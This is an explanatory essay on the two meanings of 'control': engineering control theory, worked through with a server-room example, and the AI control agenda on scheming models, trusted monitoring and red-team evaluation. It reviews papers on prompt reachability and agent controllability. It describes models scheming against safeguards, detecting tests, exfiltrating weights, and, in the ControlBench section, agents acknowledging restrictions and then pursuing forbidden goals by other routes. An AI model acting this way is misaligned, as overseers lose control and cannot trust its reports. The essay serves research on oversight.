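# AI control and control theory: two meanings of "control" and what they share

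## The two meanings of "control"

Control theory is the mathematical study of how to make a dynamic system behave as desired by measuring it and acting on it. A dynamic system is anything whose condition changes over time. Engineers use control theory to design thermostats, cruise control, aircraft autopilots and chemical plants. AI control is a much younger research agenda within AI safety. It aims to make an AI model safe to use even if the model tries to defeat the safeguards around it. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023, according to *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

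Researchers in both fields study monitoring and intervention, and talk about keeping a system within bounds. People disagree about whether one field grew out of the other, and whether it should have, though these similarities make it natural to assume that it did.

"Control" had several meanings before AI researchers adopted the word. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects some of them. In military usage, control is a commander's authority over the activities of other organisations, and in management it is the process by which managers make sure that staff carry out a strategy. Many of these senses trace back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who in 1948 described control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system towards a goal. Chin and colleagues complain that writing about "loss of control" to AI rarely defines control.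 They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than an engineer's definition so that it can cover governments and schoolteachers as well as machines.

### Control theory

The textbook definition is narrower. Chin and colleagues quote a 1990 definition by Doyle and co-authors, in which the objective is to make some output, y, behave in a desired way by manipulating some input, u.

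Picture a server room that somebody wants to hold at a fixed temperature. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room exceeds that temperature. The corridor outside is already at the right temperature, so each minute a tenth of the excess leaks away through the walls. The machines add one degree a minute. A cooling unit can take heat out. In symbols,

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + d, with d = 1.

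The room is the *plant*, the system the engineer is trying to steer. Its *state* is the set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system will evolve. Here the state is a single number, x. The *input* u is the controller's action, and a negative u means cooling. The *output* is the sensor's reading, in this case x itself. The *target* is x = 0. The heat from the machines, d, is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that the controller does not choose.

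With the cooling off, u is zero. A room that starts at the target warms to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and keeps climbing until the leak through the walls balances the heat from the machines. That happens when x = 0.9x + 1, which gives x = 10.

Now the cooling unit responds to the thermometer by the rule u = −0.5x. Substituting the rule into the equation gives x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + 1. The room falls from 10 degrees to 5, then to 3, 2.2 and 1.88, and settles at 1/0.6, or about 1.67. This is *feedback*, in which the controller chooses its next action based on a measurement of what its earlier actions produced.

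The room does not settle at zero error because a controller that acts in proportion to the error does nothing when the error is zero, yet the machines never stop adding heat. At 1.67 degrees, the cooling removes 0.83 of a degree a minute and the walls leak the other 0.17, which together cancel the heat from the machines. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a standard textbook on feedback systems, gives the general rule that proportional action alone does not force the error to zero. The usual remedy is integral action, a response to the accumulated sum of past errors. If the cooling unit also subtracts a tenth of that running sum, the room settles at the target, because the sum keeps growing until the cooling matches the heat.

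An engineer who knew for certain that d = 1 would not need the thermometer. Setting u = −1 permanently cancels the heat and brings the room to exactly zero, which is better than the feedback rule's 1.67. Engineers call this *open-loop* control because no measurement alters the action. But if the machines start producing two degrees a minute, the open-loop room drifts up to 10, while the room under the simple feedback rule settles at 3.33. The feedback rule cuts the resting error to a sixth of its uncontrolled value for any d, and nobody has to know d in advance.

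Feedback can also do harm. If the rule is u = −kx, where the *gain* k sets how strongly the controller reacts, the state follows x(t+1) = (0.9 − k)x(t) + 1. The multiplier 0.9 − k determines how x behaves over time.

| Gain k | Multiplier | Resting error | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | climbs slowly, then settles |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.67 | settles smoothly |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | settles in one step |
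| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.625 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | −1.1 | none | swings grow without limit |

A system is *stable*, in FBSwiki's sense, if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. This room is stable if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. If k = 0.5 and the disturbance varies from minute to minute between −1 and 1, a room that starts within 1.67 degrees of the target stays within 1.67 degrees of it. With k = 2, no such bound exists. The table also shows that no rule in this family can reduce the resting error to half a degree and remain stable, because that would take a gain of 1.9, at which the swings no longer die away.

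Most real plants have more than one state variable, and two further questions then arise: can the inputs move all of them, and can the sensors reveal all of them? For the simplest class of models, engineers write

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t),

where x is now a list of n numbers. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B where the inputs act, and C what the sensors report.

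A system is *controllable* if its inputs can drive the state to any desired value. This is true exactly when the matrix formed by placing B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side has rank n, meaning it has n independent columns. B gives the effect of an input applied at the last step, AB gives the effect of an input applied one step earlier, and so on. If the columns together span the whole space, then for any state there is a sequence of inputs that reaches it.

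A system is *observable* if an engineer who knows the inputs can work out the state from the measured outputs. As in the test for controllability, the engineer builds a matrix and checks its rank, this time by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ and checking whether the result has n independent rows. Each row represents the information that one more reading gives about the starting state.

A simple example of a system that fails the observability test has two constant quantities and one sensor that reads only their sum. C is the row (1, 1). Since nothing changes, CA is also (1, 1), so the rank is 1, but the test requires 2. The pair 3 and 7 gives a reading of 10 at every step, as does the pair 6 and 4, so the sensor can never distinguish them. Suppose instead that the first quantity halves at every step. The second row becomes (0.5, 1), the rank rises to 2, and the second reading distinguishes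 the pairs, since it is 8.5 for the first and 7 for the other. Observability therefore depends on how the plant moves as well as on where the sensor is. Controllability can fail in the same way. An input that adds the same amount to two constant quantities can't change the difference between them.

All of this requires a model of the system. Someone has to know A, B and C, at least within stated limits, before the tests can be run or a bound such as 1.67 has any meaning. An engineer can work these out for a server room in a morning. How far anyone can do so for a large language model is disputed.

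### AI control

Redwood Research's *AI Control* page defines a controlled AI as one that cannot do damage, however badly misaligned it is. A misaligned model is one whose goals conflict with those of its developers. Because the definition depends on what the model can do, tests of control measure its capability to subvert the safeguards, not its inclination to do so.

An earlier essay, Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, compares control with the more familiar aim of alignment. Both respond to the risk of *scheming*, a model's covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of its developers. Alignment work tries to make sure that models are not scheming, while control work tries to make sure that a scheming model would not succeed. If a developer invests in both, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail.

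The essay also defines control more exactly. A set of safety techniques has the "control property" if potentially scheming models cannot find and carry out a subversion strategy with more than a small probability of causing an unacceptable outcome. One such outcome is a model copying its own weights, the numbers that constitute it, off the company's servers. Under this definition, whether a model is controlled depends on both the model and its safeguards. Safeguards that control this year's model may fail to control its successor, and a model too weak to do serious harm counts as controlled even without safeguards.

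On its own, the definition would also cover a model that nobody ever switches on. CSET adds that the goal is to get useful work out of AI agents even when they intentionally misbehave. Every safeguard therefore reduces usefulness or takes up computing power or skilled people's time, and researchers compare safeguards by weighing the safety each one adds against these drawbacks.

The agenda divides models into *untrusted models*, which are capable and might be scheming, and *trusted models*, which their developers judge unlikely to be scheming, usually because they are weaker. Short of a fundamental breakthrough, Redwood Research knew of no way to rule out scheming with confidence except in models too limited to be plausible schemers, such as GPT-4. A model can make mistakes and still be trusted, as long as it isn't working against the people who use it.

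Two arrangements recur in descriptions of the field. In *trusted monitoring*, a trusted model rates how suspicious the untrusted model's outputs are, so that people or software can check or block some of them. In *trusted editing*, a trusted model revises the untrusted model's output before anyone uses it. Some descriptions mistakenly call this "untrusted editing", even though the trusted model does the editing. The mistake is easy to make because "untrusted monitoring" is a real term for arrangements in which an untrusted model serves as the monitor, under extra precautions.

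Researchers test such arrangements in an adversarial game between two teams. The *blue team* designs the safeguards, and the *red team* looks for strategies that an untrusted model could use to cause an unacceptable outcome. Catching the model attempting such a strategy counts as a win for the blue team, because Redwood reasons that a developer who has caught a model doing this will treat the situation very differently afterward.

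The game produces an estimate, and its quality depends on how good the red team was. If an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1 per cent, Redwood Research would put the real figure at about 5 to 20 per cent if the models are scheming, because the evaluation may have failed. The 1.67-degree bound for the server room includes no such allowance, although it holds only as far as the equation describes the room.

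AI companies have since put the agenda into practice, and its scope has become less clear. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a conference that it hosted with Redwood Research, describes control as both an approach to risk assessment and a class of techniques that might pass the assessment. OpenAI told the 200 or so attendees that it monitors the traffic of its internal coding agents with frontier models. This differs considerably from having a weaker trusted model watch a stronger one. OpenAI had not observed scheming, though it was detecting other kinds of misbehaviour. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. One speaker gave a talk on control for models that are not schemers.

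The two fields share fewer terms than the common name suggests. In control theory, a system is "controllable" if inputs can take its state anywhere, whereas a model is "controlled" in Redwood's sense if certain outcomes stay out of reach. A controllable system can still do a great deal of damage, as a guided missile can, and a model could be controlled even if nobody knew how to steer its behaviour to a chosen value. Control theory also has methods for keeping a state out of a forbidden region, which are closer to Redwood's meaning than the thermostat is.

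### One document with both meanings

Specialists can keep the two senses apart, but this is harder in documents for a wider readership, as the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* shows. Scientists, AI companies and officials draw up this list around a conference that Singapore hosts. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the first edition.

That edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), sorts technical safety research into risk assessment, development and control. The control chapter begins with the engineering sense of the word, which is managing a system's behaviour "to achieve a desired outcome", even in the face of disturbances or uncertainties, and often in a feedback loop. A box adds Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls. All of this is control in Wiener's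 sense. A few pages later, the chapter discusses AI systems that may "actively and strategically attempt to undermine control mechanisms". There it uses the phrase "AI control", in quotation marks, for setups that work even if an untrusted system is trying to subvert them. The chapter places these setups under the use of non-agentic AI systems as guardrails, which is odd because Redwood's definition doesn't require the overseer to be non-agentic.

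CSET cites the *Consensus* as a document that includes a section on AI control. But *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a summary that officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote for the OECD's AI policy site, gives the engineering definition and doesn't mention systems that resist their overseers. A policymaker who read only the summary would not know that the *Consensus* also covers the second meaning.

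The 2026 edition, from a meeting in May of that year, keeps the engineering definition and puts more weight on the adversarial material. Its control chapter opens by reporting that behaviour which undermines control has become a difficult practical problem for safety testing, where models find loopholes in evaluations and can often detect when they are being tested. One part of the chapter covers "conventional" monitoring and intervention, which suit many kinds of AI system regardless of their intelligence and often parallel methods in cybersecurity and content moderation. The other part covers highly capable systems that may try to undermine the controls on them. The new edition also gives societal resilience, which the 2025 edition covered under control, its own chapter.

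The split is sensible, because an unreliable chatbot and a model working against its overseers call for different evidence, as the editors of the 2026 chapter evidently recognise. But the single definition at the top covers both parts, and it lists only disturbances and uncertainties as things a controller has to cope with. The chapter doesn't settle whether a system that chooses its behaviour to get past a monitor is another disturbance, like the heat in the server room, or something the engineering definition was never meant to cover. The two parts also overlap. Both cite the 2023 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research that introduced AI control, one for conventional monitoring under adversarial pressure and the other for the oversight of highly capable systems. The chapter no longer uses the phrase "AI control" as the name of an agenda.

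The 2026 edition is also unclear about feedback. Its introduction lists feedback loops alongside disturbances and uncertainties as things that a controlled system may be "faced with", as though feedback were a problem to overcome rather than the controller's main tool. This looks like an editing slip, because the control chapter describes the role of feedback correctly. A harder case is one of that chapter's examples, a classifier that filters a chatbot's responses before they reach the user. The filter measures and acts, but the example includes no measurement that feeds back to change what the filter or the chatbot does next.

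A diagram caption in the 2025 edition touches on a related difficulty. An external filter can count as part of a system's design or as control over the system, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. The filter is a controller if the system is the language model alone, but a component if the system includes both.

The ambiguity can affect how people read policy. CSET reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommends a federal programme to develop "AI control systems", and interprets this as an endorsement of AI control. An engineer who read the phrase without that interpretation could reasonably expect the programme to fund autopilots.

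### Three views of the relation

One view is that AI safety should be built on control theory. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research should centre on formal optimal control, the branch that looks for the best inputs by some stated measure of cost. He counts existing work on AI control protocols among the empirical efforts that lack the formal basis other technologies have. The idea of applying control theory to AI safety is older than the AI control agenda. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) carried the concepts of controllability and observability over from machines to artificial general intelligence and called control theory "directly applicable" even to superintelligent systems. More recently, Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, used control theory's equations to describe AI agents that retune, switch or redesign the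 controllers they operate within. This shows how widely the vocabulary can be applied, though an agent with authority over a controller is a different case from a model that schemes against one. There is also some interest in formality within AI control. According to *ControlConf 2026*, Jonathan Bostock argued at that year's conference for treating control protocols as formal mathematical objects because their failures are too subtle to catch by intuition, though he may not have had control theory's mathematics in mind.

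A second view is that the two fields share only a name, and that AI control is a form of security. Redwood's essay suggests this when it compares handling a possible schemer to running a company that assumes some of its employees are compromised and makes sure they cannot do much damage. On this view, the relevant experts are people who deal with insider threats, and stability proofs do not address the problems AI control is trying to solve.

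The remaining view is that the fields meet in the engineering field of *runtime assurance*, in which an unverified controller may act only while a monitor can still hand over to a verified fallback. The Simplex architecture is the classic design. Similar designs have begun to appear around language models. *The CASE Framework* (2026), in a survey of ways to govern AI agents, describes industrial control systems that contain a language model. Once the model has used up its allotted attempts, safety overrides transfer control to conservative fallback policies or to human operators. These designs resemble trusted monitoring because both have a capable component that nobody fully trusts and a simpler one that can step in. How deep the resemblance goes depends on whether the engineer's guarantee holds when the unverified component chooses its actions to defeat the monitor, and on whether checking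 an output and blocking it counts as feedback.

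## The case for building AI safety on formal control theory

Perrier bases his case on two complaints about AI safety research, one of which is that its results lack generality. A team typically tests a safeguard on a few models and reports how often it worked. The result applies to those models under those tests, and gives no firm basis for predicting how the safeguard will perform on a new model or alongside another safeguard. By contrast, the server room engineer's 1.67-degree bound covers every disturbance within the stated limits, including patterns that nobody has tried. Perrier wants AI safety to have results of this kind, and he calls their absence the formalisation problem.

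Perrier also complains that the field has no shared account of where each safeguard acts. Alignment work ranges from chip design to legislation, and a team building an output filter has no agreed way to state its assumptions about the training data or the underlying operating system. He calls this the coordination problem.

Perrier favours stochastic control, the branch of control theory for systems with random behaviour, which can give a bound that holds with a stated high probability. Some researchers hope instead to prove AI systems safe by deduction, so that the conclusion holds absolutely as long as the assumptions do. Perrier sees his approach as a complement to theirs, but a more practical one for language models, whose outputs are partly random. He wants researchers to keep red-teaming and training on human feedback, but to set this work in a framework with an explicit model of the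 system, so that a regulator could see what a safety claim depends on.

It is easy to imagine uses for some of the ideas he suggests borrowing. People can rate only a small share of a model's outputs, and control engineers have long experience of extracting information from scarce, noisy measurements. Researchers who alter a model's internal activations to change its behaviour would also benefit from being able to predict beforehand how much the behaviour will change.

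### The ten-layer stack

To deal with the coordination problem, Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, which he calls the Alignment Control Stack. Each layer has things to measure and ways to act on it.

| Layer | Examples of measurements | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | temperature, power draw, hardware errors | voltage regulation, scheduling of work |
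| 2. System software | memory use, logs | resource limits, sandboxing (confining a program) |
| 3. AI framework | size of training steps | clipping (a cap on the size of a step) |
| 4. Model architecture | number of parameters, depth | choice of structure, removal of unimportant weights |
| 5. Training process | error on training and test data | choice of data, objective and learning rate |
| 6. Behavioural output | accuracy, toxicity scores | output filters, escalation to a person |
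| 7. Interpretability and explanation | quality of explanations of the model's behaviour | edits to the model's internals |
| 8. Preference and reward | people's ratings of outputs | models trained to predict those ratings, written principles |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | rates of cooperation and conflict | incentives, communication protocols |
| 10. Societal impact | employment, public trust | law, industry standards, audits |

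The layers affect one another. A badly chosen training set in layer 5 can defeat a sophisticated output filter in layer 6, and a harm that shows up in layer 10 may require changes to the data or the architecture. Perrier proposes that the controller in each layer should guarantee some bound on its layer's behaviour, which designers of the layer above can rely on. Engineers build machines this way. The designer of an autopilot doesn't model the motor that moves the rudder, because she has a specification of how quickly and accurately the rudder reaches a commanded angle. The same approach would make safety claims about AI more exact. For instance, a guarantee about a model's outputs would have to cover both the randomness in how the model picks its words and the errors that noisy training leaves in its weights.

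The stack is useful as a checklist. A developer could use it to see that a sandbox and an output filter sit in different layers, and to ask what happens to the filter if the sandbox fails. But the ten layers are not all parts of one running system. Layer 1 is equipment, layer 5 is a stage in the model's production, and layer 7 is a set of methods for examining the model. Making a correction from layer 6 to layer 5 means retraining the model, which is a very slow feedback loop.

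The bounds that would join the layers also exist mainly for the lowest ones. Perrier describes control in layers 1 to 4 as well understood. In the middle layers, he says, the states have very many dimensions and are only partly observable, and in the upper ones technical control mixes with economics and politics. He accepts that the controls in layer 10 are mostly laws and other human institutions. *The CASE Framework* uses control theory much more narrowly, only for the individual agent. It assigns groups of agents to the theory of complex adaptive systems, human oversight to cybernetics, and large fleets to operations engineering, on the ground that you cannot learn how failures spread among two hundred agents from a guardrail that stabilises one. Perrier would use dynamic game theory here, which he counts among the control theorist's tools.

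### Objections and replies

Critics of Perrier's programme say that language models are too large and irregular for it. A model has billions of parameters, its dynamics are highly nonlinear, and some of its behaviour emerges only from the interaction of many parts. Perrier replies that control theory has tools for systems nobody can fully specify. Robust control allows for errors in the engineer's model of the system, and stochastic control allows for noise. Model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead and replans after each one, gives up exact optimality to run in real time. Engineers who steer robot swarms already deal with emergent behaviour.

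This answers the objection that control theory requires perfect knowledge, but control theory still requires some. A robust controller needs a bound on how wrong its model of the system can be, and a stochastic one needs a description of the noise. For the server room, an engineer can get both by logging the temperature for a week. There is no agreed way to get them for a language model in an unfamiliar setting, and without them the theorems can't be applied. Perrier's list of future research begins with building tractable and faithful models of AI agents, using interpretability findings to choose the state variables. Making formal control theory central to the field now would mean relying on models that have yet to be built.

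Another worry is that a controller pursues whatever objective people write down, and people leave things out. This is usually called Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Perrier answers that the problem affects every method that optimises, and that control theory offers worst-case methods which can allow for attempts to game the objective. He is right that the problem is general, but worst-case methods mostly protect performance, as the objective measures it, from bad disturbances and modelling errors. Suppose the objective for the server room counts temperature and ignores humidity. A controller that holds the temperature under the worst possible heat load could still let the machines corrode. An engineer can require good performance on every objective in some set, but somebody still has to make sure that the set includes the right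 one.

Many practitioners would rather deploy gradually, watch what happens and make corrections. Perrier accepts learning from experience, but points out that control theory has its own methods for it, such as adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts as it learns about the system it controls. He argues that developers need principles to tell them when and how to adapt. Even where nobody can build a good model, he thinks the theory can guide the design of practical rules or bound the uncertainty. This modest position is easier to accept than the claim that formal control theory should be central to alignment.

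### The toy model

Perrier illustrates his proposal with a small model that joins layer 5, training, to layer 6, behaviour. In the notation used for the server room,

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t) and y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t).

The state w is the list of the model's n weights. The input u is the update that training applies at each step. Training uses small random batches of data, so each step also adds random error, ξ. The output y is a single score for safety or performance, such as a toxicity rating. The list c gives each weight's contribution to the score, and v is measurement noise. The controller's task is to hold the score near a target while keeping the weights and updates small.

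Problems with linear equations, quadratic costs and bell-curve noise have a textbook solution in two parts. A *Kalman filter* estimates the state from the noisy outputs, and a feedback rule acts on the estimate as if it were the true state. A theorem, the separation principle, guarantees that the two parts can be designed separately without making the result worse. Perrier uses the steady-state version of the filter, which applies the same correction at every step, and concludes that the filter and feedback rule are jointly optimal even though the controller sees only the score.

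We can check this quickly with the rank tests. A is the identity matrix I, because the weights stay the same without updates or noise. B is −I, which has rank n, so the system is controllable and a single update can take the weights anywhere.

The system fails the observability test badly. C is the single row cᵀ, and since A is the identity, CA and every later row of the observability matrix also equal cᵀ. The matrix has rank 1, but the test requires rank n. This is the earlier example of a sensor that reads the sum of two constant quantities, except that there may now be billions of quantities.

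The steady-state filter then runs into trouble. Such a filter needs a fixed matrix P that describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training noise, which records how large the random errors are and how they vary together, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, then P must satisfy

P = P − Pc(cᵀPc + σ²)⁻¹cᵀP + Σ.

The two lone P's cancel, which leaves

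Pc cᵀP / (cᵀPc + σ²) = Σ.

The numerator on the left is Pc, a list of n numbers, multiplied by its own transpose, so it has rank at most one. If Σ has rank above one, the equation has no solution and the constant filter in Perrier's solution does not exist. Σ has rank above one whenever training noise pushes the weights in more than one independent direction, which is to be expected with many weights and random batches of data.

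A case with two weights shows what goes wrong. Suppose the score measures only the first weight, and all the noise variances are 1. The variance of the error in predicting the first weight settles at about 1.62, because each new score corrects the estimate. The scores contain no information about the second weight, so the variance of its prediction error rises by 1 at every step. If the controller starts with the exact values of both weights, its typical error on the second is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

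A filter is still possible for a training run of fixed length. Instead of solving for a constant P, the engineer starts from the initial uncertainty and updates P step by step. The result is finite after any finite number of steps, and the separation principle still applies. No single filter can work indefinitely, though, because the estimate of the unseen weights gets worse as training goes on. Perrier's cost function covers a fixed number of steps, and his appendix sets out the time-varying filter in its continuous-time form, so he already had the means to do this. His feedback rule also needs correcting, because as printed it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards the desired weights in the cost function.

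Adding weight decay, a small change to the training rule, would restore the steady state. Many developers use this technique, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the weights shrink by 1 per cent, A becomes 0.99I, and the error variance for the second weight levels off at about 50. The rank is still 1, but a steady-state filter can work without full observability as long as whatever the sensor doesn't measure decays by itself. Engineers call this weaker property detectability.

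The engineer could also track only the score instead of the weights. The noise-free score, cᵀw, is a single number with its own simple equation, and a filter for it does settle. A controller could hold the score near the target indefinitely while the weights drifted in every direction that leaves it unchanged. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the score as evidence of safety, because two models with the same score can differ in everything the score doesn't measure.

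The failed filter matters less for the wider proposal than one of the model's assumptions does. A developer has the weights in a file, so she doesn't need to infer them from a safety score. If the controller may read the file, the output is w itself and the rank is n. The hardest part is finding c. Perrier's toy model is tractable because it takes c as known and treats the score as a weighted sum of the weights. In reality, nobody can tell from billions of weights how a model will behave, and a large part of interpretability research exists because of that.

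Still, the episode lends some support to formal methods. The rank test exposes the mistake in one line, while a similar gap in an informal argument about layers and safeguards could go unnoticed for years.

### Control theory without an explicit model

In the same month as Perrier's paper, a group of control engineers and computer scientists proposed a different way to bring the fields together. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) give particular attention to physical machines whose failures endanger people. They admire how control engineers define properties such as stability and robustness in general terms, then make them concrete for each kind of system. AI researchers, by contrast, have many tests that each suit one method or application. Ullrich and colleagues propose a general approach to analysing AI systems,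 which they call "data control".

Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that it is challenging to transfer safety analysis from control engineering to AI in a direct and general way, because control engineering's methods concentrate on explicit mathematical descriptions of a system. The equation for the server room is an explicit description, whereas a trained neural network is an implicit one, since its behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote down by hand. When digital computers arrived, engineers reworked continuous-time control theory for systems that change in steps, but Ullrich and colleagues judge the move to implicit systems notably harder.

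To a control engineer, stability concerns how a system behaves over time, but in some recent machine-learning research it means that a learned relationship keeps working when the data change. Most AI systems have been static mappings, according to Ullrich and colleagues. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a label, and that label doesn't affect the next one. The engineer's question of whether errors grow over time has little meaning for such a system, but it is meaningful for networks with internal memory and for systems that plan with a learned model of the world. Ullrich and colleagues therefore want to sort AI systems into static, non-stationary and dynamic ones, and to define stability, robustness and sensitivity in general terms that researchers can make specific to each class. They say these concepts will need a partly radical reinterpretation.

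With this flexibility, control theory's theorems may no longer apply. Its stability results are about dynamic systems, so new results would have to be proved for a definition that also fits a static classifier. Perrier's toy model keeps the theorems, but does so by assuming an explicit system that no language model resembles. Ullrich and colleagues point to places where the existing methods already work, such as safety filters that use model predictive control to check a learning controller's actions. They add that such methods cover only a selection of AI systems.

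### Controllability as what a prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues took a definition from control theory and measured it on real language models. They asked which outputs a person can obtain from a model by choosing the prompt. They knew of only one earlier attempt, by Soatto and colleagues, whose analysis covered only "meaningful sentences". Since people can type anything into a prompt, Bhargava and colleagues wanted a framework that also allows for nonsense.

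In their framework, the state is the whole text so far, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The input is the tokens the user adds, and the output is the most recent stretch of text. An output is *reachable* from a starting text if some input leads the model to produce it. It doesn't count if the user types the desired output. A model is *output controllable* if every output is reachable from every starting text. Unlike the server room, this system has a state that gets longer at each step. The user and the model also take turns adding to it, whereas the cooling unit and the machines act on the room at the same time.

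No one can check every text, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version of controllability, using a dataset of starting texts paired with target outputs. A model is *k-ε controllable* on that dataset if prompts of at most k tokens can make it produce at least a fraction 1 − ε of the targets.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" also proves a limit for self-attention, the component in which the tokens of a text exchange information. The output that an attention layer computes from the starting text alone can be split into a part in the direction of the desired output and a part at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel the part at right angles, and a prompt of k tokens can contribute at most kγ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the starting text and the permitted size of the prompt's token vectors. If the part at right angles is larger than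 kγ for any token, no prompt of that length reaches the desired output. Because kγ grows in proportion to k, the result rules out fewer outputs when the prompt is longer. It applies to a single attention layer, while a language model stacks many of them with other operations in between.

Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models of the time, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, on starting texts from Wikipedia. They had the model always choose its most likely next token, and ran an automated search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the text, would make the model choose the target token.

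The first target was the token that actually came next in the article. For every model, the search found a successful prompt for more than 97 per cent of 5,000 texts, each 8 to 32 tokens long. When the targets were the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely to follow each of 25 texts, the success rate was at least 85 per cent. When the targets were drawn evenly from the whole range between the most and least likely tokens, the search reached 46.43 per cent of them for Falcon-7b. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets the search reached, improbable tokens needed prompts about as long as probable ones did.

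These percentages are lower limits, because failing to find a prompt doesn't show that none exists. They also concern only a single token. The finding about unlikely tokens still matters for safety, because a low initial probability doesn't guarantee that an output is unreachable.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended the approach from single tokens to whole conversations, and from language models to image generators. They also replaced the search with random sampling, which allowed them to attach a statistical guarantee. Their output is some measurable attribute of the response, such as a score for how formal the prose is. They divide the range of scores into N bins and draw m prompts at random. If a random prompt lands in a given bin with probability at least p, then all m prompts miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such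 bin is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the sample must satisfy

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and m must also be no smaller than N. With ten bins and with p and δ both at 5 per cent, 104 prompts are enough. The calculation needs no knowledge of what goes on inside the model.

Reachability concerns one opening of a conversation. Cheng and colleagues accept a value as controllable if it can be reached from at least a set share of openings, nine in ten in their experiments. To estimate which values are controllable, they draw many openings and keep the values that they could reach from all of them. If the tolerated error and the risk of exceeding it are each 5 per cent, their formula gives 57 openings. A mistake about any one opening can spoil the result, so each of the 57 estimates needs far more than 95 per cent confidence. At 99.9 per cent, with ten bins as before, each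 estimate takes 180 prompts. Assessing one attribute of one model with an overall confidence of roughly 90 per cent therefore takes about 10,000 conversations.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave it the requested and measured scores. Without examples, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target even though the feedback showed how far off they were. The server room also overshot at a gain of 1.5, though nobody has measured a gain for these conversations.

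Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the range, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Random answers would miss by about 0.33. Models did better on simpler requests, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length. The best image generator had a median error of about 3.5 when asked for a specific number of objects from 0 to 20. The generators were worse at putting an object in a requested place. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and that researchers should test for it in each case instead of assuming it.

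The guarantee from Cheng and colleagues holds only for the kinds of prompt, opening and measurement that the researcher chose, and it ignores any bin that a random prompt would hit with probability below p. That is reasonable for checking whether ordinary users can get formal prose, but much less reassuring for checking whether an attacker can get a forbidden output, because attackers look for rare prompts. Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe. By their formula, it would take about 3.7 million samples to be 95 per cent confident of catching an unsafe output that one random prompt in a million produces, and the result would still apply only to the kind of prompt sampled. They mention adversarial inputs as a possible future use of the method.

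Both papers take their central definitions from control theory, and the sampling method of Cheng and colleagues builds on techniques that control researchers developed for systems with unknown equations. But one paper's proofs rest on linear algebra and the other's on elementary probability, and neither uses the rank test, because language models are not linear. The user chooses the inputs, and neither paper's experiments cover a model that chooses its outputs to get past a safeguard, which is the case AI control was designed for. To a user, a high score means that the model will do as asked, but to a developer it can also mean that prompts will draw out things the model should never produce.

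### Controllability as authority over an agent

A position paper from May 2026 uses "controllability" for something else. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety requires "effective controllability". By this they mean that people can reliably stop, override, redirect or constrain an AI system while it is running, and that the system remains useful when nobody is doing so. Their concern is that training shapes what a model tends to do, and that a tendency is no substitute for a stop button. They list five properties that a controllable system should have:

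- authority, so that higher-priority instructions win over the task at hand;
- interruptibility, so that a stop signal ends the activity and the agent can't resume it by another route;
- runtime enforceability, so that limits bind during use and don't depend on training alone;
- persistence, so that a restriction still applies many steps later;
- auditability, so that people can inspect what happened.

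Li and colleagues built a benchmark called ControlBench to show that current systems fall short. It has 900 tasks in six categories of risk. Each task gives an agent an objective, a restriction and a forbidden course of action, and the agent fails if it makes material progress on the forbidden course. The researchers tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with GPT-5.2. The agent failed on 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 58 per cent when it had publicly available safety add-ons and 59 per cent when it had an automated system for selecting such add-ons. In the worst category, gathering information about internal systems, all three versions failed at least 90 per cent of the time. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the forbidden goal by another path.

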